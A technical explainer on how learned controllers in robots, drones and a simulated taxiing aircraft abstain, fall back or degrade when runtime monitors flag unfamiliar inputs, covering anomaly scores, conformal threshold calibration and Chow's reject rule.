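# Abstain, Fall Back or Degrade: How Learned Controllers Respond to Unfamiliar Inputs

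## What the three responses are, and why a controller needs them

A learned controller uses a model trained on data for perception, prediction or choice of action. Driverless cars, delivery drones and robot arms all use learned controllers. These controllers tend to work well on inputs that resemble the training data, but they can fail without warning on inputs that do not. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data and liable to produce an unreliable output.

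No training set covers everything a machine will encounter in the open world, so designers plan in advance how the system will respond to unfamiliar inputs. It can *abstain*, withholding the learned controller's decision and instead holding, stopping or asking someone else. It can *fall back*, handing control to a backup controller that the designers have shown to be safe under stated assumptions. Or it can *degrade*, continuing to operate with a changed objective or tighter limits that put safety before task performance. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the running system, raises the alarm that triggers any of these responses.

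### The control loop

A control loop runs through the same few steps over and over, often many times a second. Sensors observe the machine and its surroundings, the controller picks an action, motors or brakes carry it out, and the machine ends up in a new state. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, write one turn of the loop as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

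Here $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$ (position, heading and speed, for instance), $u_t$ is the action, $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $f$ describes the physics. The controller has access only to an observation $z_t$ of the state, typically a camera image plus a few conventional measurements. The system counts as safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the state and the action stay within permitted limits at every step of the run. The designer chooses the risk $\delta$.

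A learned model can sit at more than one point in this loop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and places the learned models in understanding and deciding. In some designs the model only estimates the state, and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. Other designs use one network from camera to motor. OpenVLA, the robot policy examined in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), is a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into robot movements. When something goes wrong, a modular system can discard a bad estimate and still have a working controller and its other sensors, but a single end-to-end network has no separate estimate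 to discard.

Feedback lets errors build on each other, because a wrong action changes the state, and the next image may be even less like the training images. Errors also come in runs, since rain that spoils one estimate is likely to spoil the next hundred. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that training usually shuffles together images from many trips in different weather, while a vehicle on one trip will probably meet only one kind.

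### An aircraft taxiing in the rain

The 2023 paper contains a simple example that can illustrate the whole subject. In a photorealistic flight simulator, an aircraft taxis down a runway at a constant target speed. A neural network uses the camera feed to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The network was trained on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings. Internal encoders measure the speed directly and stay correct in any weather. The aircraft must keep within 6 metres of the centre line, and the designers treat the network's estimates as reliable if they are off by no more than 1.3 metres and 7 degrees.

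Twenty seconds into the run, it starts to rain. The network's estimates immediately become unreliable and, with no planned response, the aircraft runs off the runway. Nothing has broken, and the network is still doing what it was trained to do, but its training included no images like these.

### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

In one sense, OOD describes a *distributional shift*, meaning that the data the system receives in use come from a different probability distribution than the training data. In the 2022 paper, Sinha and colleagues distinguish several such shifts. Under a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Rain on the runway is an example, since it changes the images but a given view still corresponds to the same position. A label shift changes how often each answer occurs, as when a pedestrian detector moves to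 a country with more pedestrians. A concept shift changes the relation itself. For example, as a drone's motors slowly wear, a learned model of its dynamics can become dangerously wrong.

The other sense, which the same paper calls *functional uncertainty*, concerns where one particular trained model's individual predictions can be trusted. Even without a distributional shift, a model can do badly on a rare input because its finite training sample contained too few like it. Competence also depends on what the model is used for. Light drizzle is a distributional shift, but if the taxiing estimate stays within 1.3 metres, the model is still competent for the job.

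Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), partly because the boundary is fuzzy. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps. At one intermediate step, the classifier had lost about 13% of its accuracy but still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly, so it is unclear whether those images count as OOD. The researchers note that, strictly speaking, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution.

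Another reason is that people judge inputs against different standards. Hodge and colleagues separate what is unfamiliar to the model from what lies outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions that the designers specified for the system. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even though the model may never have learned it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, still found inconsistent definitions four years after the Stanford paper. They list five parts of the loop that can change: the starting state, the observation, the way the system implements its policy, the dynamics and the reward. Robustness to changes in one part is weak evidence of robustness to changes in the others. Farquhar and Gal (2022),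 in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, sort OOD data into four types and similarly warn that researchers may mistake progress on a limited case for progress in general.

The choice of definition has practical effects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier trained on cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane, which shows that a model can be certain about an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues stress that models also make errors on familiar inputs and get many unfamiliar ones right. They propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, wherever the input comes from. That seems the better target for a controller, since harm comes from wrong actions rather than from unfamiliarity itself. But a running system can't check its outputs against correct answers, and unfamiliarity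 is often what a monitor can measure. The working definition of an OOD input is therefore one that is unlike the training data and on which the model may be unreliable as a result.

### The three responses on the runway

Abstaining changes *who decides*. On the wet runway, the system discards the steering command based on the network's estimate and passes the decision to a pilot or a remote operator, holding or stopping in the meantime. In the 2022 paper's household example, a robot arm does not handle an unfamiliar object because it might drop and damage it. Abstention guarantees the least of the three responses. It only keeps the doubtful model from making this one decision, and the outcome then depends on the person who takes over or on what happens while the system waits.

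Falling back changes *which controller acts*. In the simulation, a braking controller takes over and brings the aircraft to a stop. It uses the measured speed and ignores the camera, so rain in the images cannot affect its commands. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) states that the fallback controller must already have the required property (in that paper, reaching a goal), even if it performs poorly in other respects. One example is a provably stable robot-arm controller that wastes energy. At each step, a small decision rule picks either the learned policy or the fallback. The much older Simplex architecture similarly pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one.

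Degrading changes *what is being optimized*. The normal objective is to follow the centre line at the target speed. A degraded objective might be to stay on the runway at walking pace, with a limit of 3 metres from the centre line in place of 6. The network may well stay in the loop, and that is the weak point. If its estimate is wrong by many metres, a slow aircraft leaves the runway as surely as a fast one, only later. Degrading buys time and margin, and it needs some information that is still good enough to steer by. (The simulation includes only the braking. The pilot and the walking pace are illustrations.)

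Car engineers use a similar response. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, call a system *fail-degraded* if it still does its job safely after a fault, but below its nominal performance. Their example is the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip at reduced speed. Their taxonomy assumes a fault, but an OOD input can arrive when every part is working. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "graceful degradation", which in Dymond (2021), *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, refers to limiting the loss of a model's performance as its inputs move away from the training data. A controller degrades in a different sense, by changing the goal or the limits under which the whole system runs.

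### Why refusal is harder for a controller

An image classifier can decline to label a photograph and leave it for a person to review later. A controller can't postpone its decision this way, because a robot "must always choose an action to take", as Sinha and colleagues put it in 2022, even when its monitor detects a problem.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's controller stops issuing steering corrections at a speed of 5 metres per second. The aircraft is at the edge of what the designers tolerate, 1.3 metres off the centre line and pointing 7 degrees away from it. It drifts sideways at $5 \times \sin 7^\circ \approx 0.6$ metres per second and crosses the 6-metre limit in just under 8 seconds. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared instead, it stops after 12.5 metres, having drifted another 1.5 metres sideways, about 2.8 metres from the centre line. Both responses discard the network's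 output, but only braking avoids an accident.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for the actuators. It could mean sending a zero command, repeating the last command or cutting the power, and these have different results on a moving machine. Stolte and colleagues similarly note that when a component suddenly stops sending output, other components that expect continuous output will react, because the silence also carries information.

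In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had been trained to suppress a prohibited task, giving them control of simulated robot arms partway through it. The trigger was a prohibition, not an unfamiliar input, but the physical problem is the same. Some policies that never switched on a stove when they started from scratch did so in nearly every run when they took over early in the task, and in every run when they took over midway. Testing whether a policy refused at the start had therefore shown almost nothing about whether it could stop later. Leaving the task unfinished wasn't necessarily safe either, since a robot that fails to place a bottle on a rack may still be holding the bottle or may have dropped it. One suppression method prevented completion in about two thirds of runs, averaged over three groups of tasks,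 but a fifth of its runs included a physical incident such as a dropped object.

Learned controllers do not hold still by default. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) covers six trained policies in situations where the robot had no instruction, or none it could carry out, and holding still was the sensible response. All six moved, and adding a sentence to the prompt did not stop them. Designers have to build in the refusal and test it separately for each trained model.

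### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They also cite Kopetz, who writes on real-time systems, as observing that a safe state is a property of the controlled object, not the computer, so whether it is safe to switch off the computer depends on what it controls.

The taxiing aircraft has a safe stopped state. Once it has stopped on the runway, a zero command keeps it there without a camera. Trains can also stop safely at nearly any point on the line. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state because it must keep moving to stay up, and its flight-control computers may have to deliver a correct command every 10 to 100 milliseconds. The controller can abstain in the air only if someone else is ready to take over immediately. Otherwise, the system needs a backup controller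 or a degraded mode that can keep the aircraft flying.

Many machines fall in between, with a safe stopped state that they can reach only from some places. In 2023, Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that loses its vision. It can land, but not safely on a strip of ground that represents a busy road. In a second simulation, the drone loses its vision while trying to land, and the safe course is to climb away into open space. The standard target for a driverless car that cannot continue its trip is a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues note that even this state may not be safe, because a stopped car can still pose more risk than is acceptable, and other road users may have to adapt to it. Before training a policy to hold their robot arms still, Liu and colleagues tested whether holding was safe. They ran a scripted hold from the relevant states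 and dropped any task in which it failed.

### Where the responses overlap

The categories blur in practice. *InFeR* (2025) describes a recovery routine for robots that navigate by camera, and the routine combines two of the categories. When a robot meets an unfamiliar scene, it backs up through states known to be safe or turns away from the unfamiliar region. If a set number of attempts fail, it halts and asks a human for help. Backing up and turning away work like a fallback, although they follow heuristic rules, and the call for help is an abstention.

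Stops are the most common source of confusion because a stop can be either a fallback or an abstention. In this report, a stop is a fallback if the designers have established beforehand, under stated assumptions, that the stopping controller keeps the system safe. It is an abstention if the system only withholds the decision and halts or waits. Braking on the runway is therefore a fallback. Slowing down while the learned controller keeps steering is degrading, however cautious the speed. A rule like this is needed because researchers use related terms inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors use "fail-operational" for a car that carries on as normal after a fault, while others use it for a car that keeps going only until it reaches a safe state.

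A controller can also use all three responses during one event. The aircraft might slow down in drizzle, brake to a stop when the rain thickens, and then wait on the runway until a pilot decides what to do.

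## How the controller detects an unfamiliar input

At each step of the control loop, a runtime monitor receives the same observation as the learned controller and computes an anomaly score, a single number that is higher the more unusual the input looks. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the system begins its planned response.

A low threshold makes the monitor raise false alarms, which stop the aircraft on the runway for no reason. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor more likely to miss a wrong estimate, and the aircraft then keeps steering by it. Engineers therefore need a score that rises when the controller becomes unreliable, and a way to set the threshold so that they know how often the monitor will miss.

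### Where the score comes from

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar image. Sinha and colleagues used this difference, the *reconstruction error*, as the score for their taxiing aircraft in 2023, compressing each image to 64 numbers. The method assumes that unfamiliar images are harder to rebuild, which is not always true. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) cites researchers who warn that an autoencoder may rebuild anomalies well even if its training data contained none. A reconstruction score can also produce false alarms, as it did in the navigation tests in *InFeR*, where it reacted to any fine detail in the image.

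An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same job. Their outputs tend to be similar on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones, where each network extrapolates differently, so the spread of the outputs can serve as a score. However, five networks need about five times as much computation as one at every step. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) leaves ensembles out of its comparison for this reason, and because random network distillation, which needs less computation, had done better in earlier work. That method uses one network with fixed random weights and a second that learns to copy its outputs on the training data. The second network copies poorly on inputs unlike the training data, and the size of the mismatch is the score.

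A density model estimates how probable an input is, given the training data, and gives improbable inputs a high score. In robotics it often works on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the controller's image encoder produces from an image. One such score, logpZO, uses a model trained to turn random noise into embeddings like those from successful runs. The monitor runs this model backwards to turn a new embedding into noise, and an improbable embedding produces improbable noise and therefore a high score. *PREFAIL* (2026) describes a simpler method that groups the training embeddings into clusters and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster.

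A monitor can also watch the actions that the policy proposes. Many recent robot policies are generative, so they can propose different movements in the same situation, and each proposal is a plan for several future steps. Widely varying plans may all work, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore measures how consistent the plans are from one decision to the next. Its score, STAC, compares the batch of plans sampled at each decision with the previous batch over the steps that both cover, and is high if the policy keeps switching between left and right. Another option is the entropy of the sampled actions, which is low if they cluster around a few options and high if they scatter.

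### Calibrating the threshold

Engineers can conclude little from a reconstruction error of 0.3 until they know what happened in past cases with errors of that size. Sinha and colleagues set their threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that ranks a new score against those from earlier cases. The method works regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the score is.

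The engineers first record a set of runs in which they know the aircraft's true position. They count the network's estimate as a fault when it is off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. From each run with a fault, they keep only the anomaly score at the first faulty step. These scores form the set $A$, and $|A|$ is their number.

There are two reasons to use only the first faulty step in each run. First, an alarm at or before that step is enough for safety, since the backup controller then takes over for the rest of the run. Second, conformal prediction needs *exchangeable* cases, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Images within a run are not exchangeable, because one bad estimate tends to follow another. Separate runs are independent, so taking one score from each gives a valid sample.

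During operation, the monitor takes each new score $a$ and computes

$$q = \frac{(\text{number of scores in } A \text{ greater than } a) + 1}{|A|+1},$$

with a random draw to settle ties. It raises an alarm if $q \le 1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. A high score has few stored scores above it, which makes $q$ small and triggers the alarm. For runs in which a fault occurs, Sinha and colleagues prove that

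$$\text{Prob}(\text{missed detection}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \text{TV}(P, P').$$

A missed detection means the monitor raised no alarm at or before the first faulty step. (A sentence after the lemma gives $\delta + 1/(|A|+1)$ as a minimum probability of a timely warning, but the inequality and its proof show that it limits the probability of a miss.) $P$ is the distribution of states, estimates and scores at the first faulty step in the calibration runs. $P'$ is the corresponding distribution in deployment, for runs with no earlier alarm. The last term is the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $P'$, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

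Suppose that $|A| = 99$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The monitor stays silent only if at least 95 of the 99 stored scores are greater than the new one, so the threshold is effectively the fifth-lowest stored score. If deployment matches calibration, the score at the first faulty step is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the fault at that step if the score is in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5% chance. The bound is slightly looser, at $0.05 + 0.01 = 6\%$, because the middle term allows for rounding. With 50 stored scores, for example, 5% of the 51 places is 2.55, which the rule rounds up to three, giving a 5.9% chance of a miss.

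A designer who wants a *total* risk of 5% must subtract the middle term, $1/(|A|+1)$, from 5% and run the rule with the remainder. With 99 faulty runs, the remainder is 4%. With 19, it is zero, and the monitor can meet the target only by raising an alarm every time. A useful monitor therefore needs $|A| > 1/\delta - 1$, where $\delta$ is now the total risk. This means more than 19 faulty runs for a total risk of 5%, and more than 99 for 1%.

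The bound covers only missed detections. It would hold even if the score were pure noise, because the monitor would then raise an alarm at about 95% of all steps. A better score reduces false alarms. The 2023 paper also extends the bound to the whole system by adding a planner that always keeps a safe way to brake available. The aircraft then stays within its limits unless the monitor misses a fault, so the probability of a safe run is at least one minus the bound.

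### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor in X-Plane 11, the flight simulator from the taxiing example. Every run began in clear weather, like that in the network's 40,000 training images. In about a third of the runs, the view began to worsen between 13 and 19 seconds after the start. The causes included darkness, rain, snow, motion blur and image noise, at severities from barely visible to almost blinding. The researchers recorded 100 runs for calibration, using the aircraft's true position from the simulator to trigger the brakes whenever a fault occurred. They then carried out 900 test runs with the calibrated monitor controlling the brakes.

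The rate of missed detections stayed within the bound at every risk level tested. At a total risk of 5%, false alarms were close to zero. At 10%, the aircraft never broke its limits. In over 80% of the runs in which the monitor triggered the brakes, the aircraft would have failed without braking. The other stops were unnecessary.

This is good evidence that the method works under its assumptions, and the calibration took little effort compared with collecting images to retrain the network. But the test runs drew their weather from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the total variation term was zero by design. Snow was unfamiliar to the network, but the monitor had been calibrated on runs that included it. The number of faulty runs was probably also small. If only the runs with bad weather produced faults, $|A|$ was at most about 33, not far above the minimum of 20 for a total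 risk of 5%.

### When unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

The taxiing monitor scores unfamiliarity but is calibrated against actual errors. This works well if errors tend to occur on unfamiliar images, as they did in the simulated weather. Suppose that 10 of the 99 calibration faults had happened on ordinary clear mornings. The autoencoder would rebuild those images well and give them low scores, so the fifth-lowest stored score would be a normal clear-morning score. The monitor would still meet its bound, but it would raise alarms during much ordinary taxiing.

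Robots often fail on familiar inputs. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contacts, blocked views and accumulating control errors as frequent causes of failure in ordinary set-ups. It also notes that an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene without help. According to *RAFAIL* (2026), monitors that look for deviations from successful runs usually cannot tell failures from harmless deviations.

Agia tested failure detectors in a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms close a box. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image embeddings with those from earlier successful runs caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run. Another detector, STAC, caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs. The size of this gap depends on the task. An embedding detector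 did well when the robot had to push a T-shaped block, because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

STAC can miss failures in which a policy confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because the policy's successive plans agree and the score stays low. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught 44%. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the vision-language model caught 93%. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. GPT-4o, the vision-language model in the chair test, took 14 seconds on average to answer. That may be fast enough for a stalled robot arm, but the aircraft in the earlier example leaves the runway in about 8 seconds without steering corrections.

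Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, instead use a monitor, FIPER, that raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the proposed actions have high entropy, both over a short window of recent steps. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 0.5. Across five tasks, FIPER averaged 0.78, against 0.61 for the cluster-distance detector and 0.69 for logpZO. The cluster-distance detector raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

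FIPER caught 92% of the failures but interrupted 35% of the successes. When Römer and colleagues changed the rule so that either sign was enough to raise an alarm, the monitor caught every failure but interrupted 95% of the successes. Which rule is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Designers can accept many false alarms if each one only slows the vehicle for a few seconds, but not if each one calls a person to the machine.

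In *ReAP* (late 2026), Liu, Qing and colleagues describe a monitor that also evaluates the actions a robot is about to take. They trained a detector on both successful and failed runs to recognize failure in the current image. A second network uses the proposed actions to predict the detector's internal representation after the robot carries them out. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current image or the predicted representation indicates failure. The researchers compared it with other monitors on four robot policies in simulation. Their main measure, time-weighted accuracy, resembles balanced accuracy but gives more credit for earlier alarms. Each table cell gives time-weighted accuracy first and balanced accuracy second.

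| Robot policy | Random network distillation (unfamiliarity only) | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.584 / 0.715 | 0.559 / 0.808 | 0.701 / 0.770 |
| π0 | 0.751 / 0.874 | 0.683 / 0.866 | 0.780 / 0.865 |
| π0.5 | 0.667 / 0.733 | 0.645 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.785 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.537 / 0.585 | 0.541 / 0.597 | 0.651 / 0.779 |

ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy throughout, but its lead is small for π0, where the pure unfamiliarity score has the best balanced accuracy. Its main advantage is that it warns earlier. With OpenVLA, ReAP raised its alarms on average about a third of the way through failed runs, compared with about four fifths for FIPER, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. ReAP also runs faster than FIPER. Its image detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the π0.5 policy already takes. FIPER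 takes about 225 milliseconds in total because it samples the policy repeatedly. However, ReAP requires recordings of failures, while FIPER and STAC do not.

Scores for the same monitor differ widely between research groups. Agia reported a balanced accuracy above 0.9 for STAC on the block-pushing task, while Römer and colleagues measured 0.71 using Agia's data for that task but their own calibration and averaging. The measure also has a more basic problem, because a successful run usually ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A long run is therefore more likely to be a failure, regardless of what the camera shows.

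*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by replacing the monitor with a clock that only counts steps. On the block-pushing task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER. It came within 0.05 of FIPER or beat it on four of the five tasks. In a new experiment with 816 runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. Time-weighted accuracy was more reliable because the clock's alarms come late, and the clock never significantly beat FIPER on that measure. ReAP's lead in time-weighted accuracy is therefore more convincing than any of the balanced accuracies. But the researchers also found that one image-based monitor added almost no information beyond the robot's own state and actions, and they consider it unproven that monitors can give useful early warning of failures.

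Timing alone cannot explain the taxiing result. The bad weather always started after 13 seconds, but a timer set to that point would also have stopped the aircraft in clear weather, and false alarms were close to zero. The evidence for a well-calibrated unfamiliarity score is therefore stronger for modular controllers like the aircraft's, where engineers can define a fault as a measurable error in one estimate, than for single end-to-end networks, where designers have to predict failure of the whole task.

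### What calibration cannot promise

Many failure predictors are calibrated only on successful runs, since failures can be dangerous to collect. This can limit false alarms, for example to 5% of new successful runs, but it doesn't limit missed detections, the error that causes accidents. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would also need data from failed runs, which the taxiing calibration had. Even for false alarms, Römer and colleagues prove such a limit for only two of FIPER's three types of threshold, and its best results come from the third.

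The proofs also assume that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is least likely when the input is unfamiliar. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions and reports only measured performance under changed ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from known tasks to new tasks, where the assumption holds only approximately, and describes this as standard practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that thresholds can also become wrong over time as hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their behavior.

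A guarantee may also cover less than a whole run. The guarantee in *SentryVLA* (2026) applies only to a single proposed action. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, about 63% of 100-step runs will have at least one false alarm. Sinha and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem for missed detections by calibrating on one decisive step per run.

The total variation term in their bound represents any difference between calibration and deployment. If it is 0.3 in the example with 99 faulty runs, the limit on missed detections rises from 6% to 36%. Engineers cannot calculate the term in advance without further assumptions, because it depends on faults that have not happened yet. For example, an aircraft whose calibration runs included rain and snow may later encounter smoke. The autoencoder might give smoke a high score, but the calibration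 provides no evidence that it will.

One remedy is to make the calibration runs more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) started from SAFE, a monitor that predicts failure from a policy's internal activations, and added runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both its training and its calibration. On a real robot arm running π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. But a rule that always predicted failure scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. The added runs made the monitor better at ranking runs by risk in all four set-ups, though the researchers do not claim that this restores the formal guarantee.

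Sinha and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy for changes that designers know about. Before an aircraft trained on American runways enters service in Europe, its operators can make some trial runs there and recalibrate the monitor. The trials have to include enough faults, and someone has to identify those faults by measuring the true position independently. A simulator provides that measurement automatically, but on a real runway it requires extra instruments.

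## Abstaining: withholding a decision or asking for help

An alarm means the learned controller may be wrong, but withholding its decision also has drawbacks. The standard rule for weighing the risk of error against those drawbacks comes from pattern recognition. In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should leave an input unlabeled.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a system receives an input $x$ and chooses an action $u$. The cost $\ell(y,u)$ depends on the true situation $y$, which the system does not know. The best available action then has an expected cost of

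$$r(x) = \min_u \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y,u),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of situation $y$ given the input. Abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$. The average cost over all inputs is a sum with one term for each input: the probability of that input, multiplied by either $r(x)$ or $c$. The choice made for one input does not affect the other terms, so the average is lowest if every term uses the smaller number. The system should therefore act if $r(x) < c$ and abstain if $r(x) > c$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule in this general form, in which some errors can cost more than others.

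Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct action and 100 for a wrong one. Acting with an error probability of $p$ then has an average penalty of $100p$. If the penalty for abstaining is 5, the system should act only when $p$ is below 5%. For a system driving a car in fast traffic, abstaining may mean stopping in the lane and risking being hit from behind. If the penalty for that is 40, the limit rises to 40%.

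A car that acts on a decision with a 39% chance of being wrong is not safe, even if it follows Chow's rule correctly. The rule only picks whichever of two bad options has the lower expected loss. A limit that high is a sign that the designers need to give the car a better alternative to stopping in the lane.

A controller's abstention cost therefore depends on its state. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this in classification by writing the cost as $c(x)$, which gives each input its own limit. For a vehicle, the cost depends on speed, traffic, the space available for stopping and whether a person is ready to take over. The cost of an error varies too. At walking pace an error might cost 20 and a stop 1, which brings the limit back to 5%. If rain has spoiled the camera image, the system also needs another way to determine its state, such as the speed encoders on the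 taxiing aircraft.

The derivation also assumes that each decision has no effect on later ones. In a control loop, abstaining changes later inputs, so $c$ has to include all the consequences of abstaining, such as a blocked lane or a missed delivery.

The weakest point of Chow's rule is its reliance on $p(y \mid x)$. The rule is optimal if this probability is correct, but a real system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the same warning about confidence scores estimated from data. The estimate may be badly wrong on an unfamiliar input. Suppose an error has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 5. If a network estimates a 2% chance of error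 when the true chance is 30%, the system will act because the estimated loss is only 2, although the true expected loss is 30.

### What the actuators receive

A controller that abstains still has to send something to its motors and brakes, and this largely determines what the abstention costs.

One option is a *null command*, which sets every commanded value to zero. Zero joint speeds stop a robot arm, but zero joint torques let it sag under its own weight unless its brakes engage. Another option is to repeat the last command. Repeating a joint position keeps the arm still, but repeating a joint speed keeps it moving.

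On a moving vehicle, whether it is better to hold the last steering command or straighten the wheels depends on what the vehicle was doing at the time. If a car is going around a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 20 metres per second, straightening the wheels puts it a metre off its path within one second, while holding the steering angle keeps it in the bend. For the taxiing aircraft, straightening can be better. Suppose the alarm comes while the aircraft is on the centre line, pointing along the runway and turning at 2 degrees per second. If it holds that command at 5 metres per second, it reaches the 6-metre limit in just over 8 seconds, but if it straightens its wheels, it stays on the centre line.

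The system can also command a stop, but how safe that is depends on where the machine comes to rest. Or it can ask a person for help, but it then needs to use one of the other options while it waits for an answer.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, sort these options by what the system gives up. With a simpler model, a hand-written rule or a constant output, the system still gives answers, but they are less useful. Taking no action, stopping the vehicle or calling a person avoids bad answers but makes the system unavailable or requires more resources. They call all of these "fallbacks", whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe.

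### Guarantees when the data change

Chow's rule gives no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, because it relies on the model's probabilities. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on those probabilities. A classifier that makes no errors on $n$ labelled training examples from a distribution $P$ then has to label $n$ examples from a different distribution $Q$. Each error adds a loss of 1, and each abstention adds a loss of $c$. The correct labels for both sets come from the same unknown function, which belongs to a known family. The family's *VC dimension* $d$ measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

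Their algorithm considers every function in the family that fits the training labels, since any of them could be the true one. It then chooses where to abstain so that the worst of these functions would do as little damage as possible on the new inputs. The expected cost per input is at most

$$c \cdot \text{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d \log_2 (3n)}{n},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The second term is the usual error from learning with limited data.

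With $c = 0.05$ (the same ratio as 5 to 100), a distance of 0.3, $d = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.015 and the second is about 0.030, for a total of about 0.045. A classifier that never abstained could be wrong on every input its training data had missed, for a loss of about 0.3.

The algorithm achieves this without knowing which inputs are unfamiliar. If it knew, it could abstain on exactly those, and the first term would be the resulting loss. That plan is among the options the algorithm compares, so the plan it picks has a worst case at least as good. A simpler rule, abstaining whenever the training data leave the label open, can fail badly because, as Kalai and Kanade note, it may lead to abstaining on every input even if nothing has changed since training.

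The guarantee is hard to use in a control loop. The algorithm needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which earlier work showed to be necessary. A vehicle that drives into rain has no such batch at first, and the images it then collects are not independent. The guarantee also bounds an average loss that penalizes every abstention equally, but the harm a vehicle risks by abstaining changes from second to second.

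A different rule limits how often the system may use the model on each input. Suppose that testing has shown the model's average cost on training inputs to be at most 1, but nobody knows how that cost is spread over the inputs. In the worst case, it is all concentrated on the input that has become most common relative to the training data. To limit the expected damage to $\lambda$, the system uses the model on input $x$ with probability

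$$\pi(x) = \min\left(1,\; \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)$$

and otherwise abstains. If abstaining costs $c$, the worst-case expected cost is

$$c\Big(1 - \sum_x \min\big(p_{\text{test}}(x),\, \lambda\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\big)\Big) + \lambda,$$

and the designer picks the $\lambda$ that makes this smallest.

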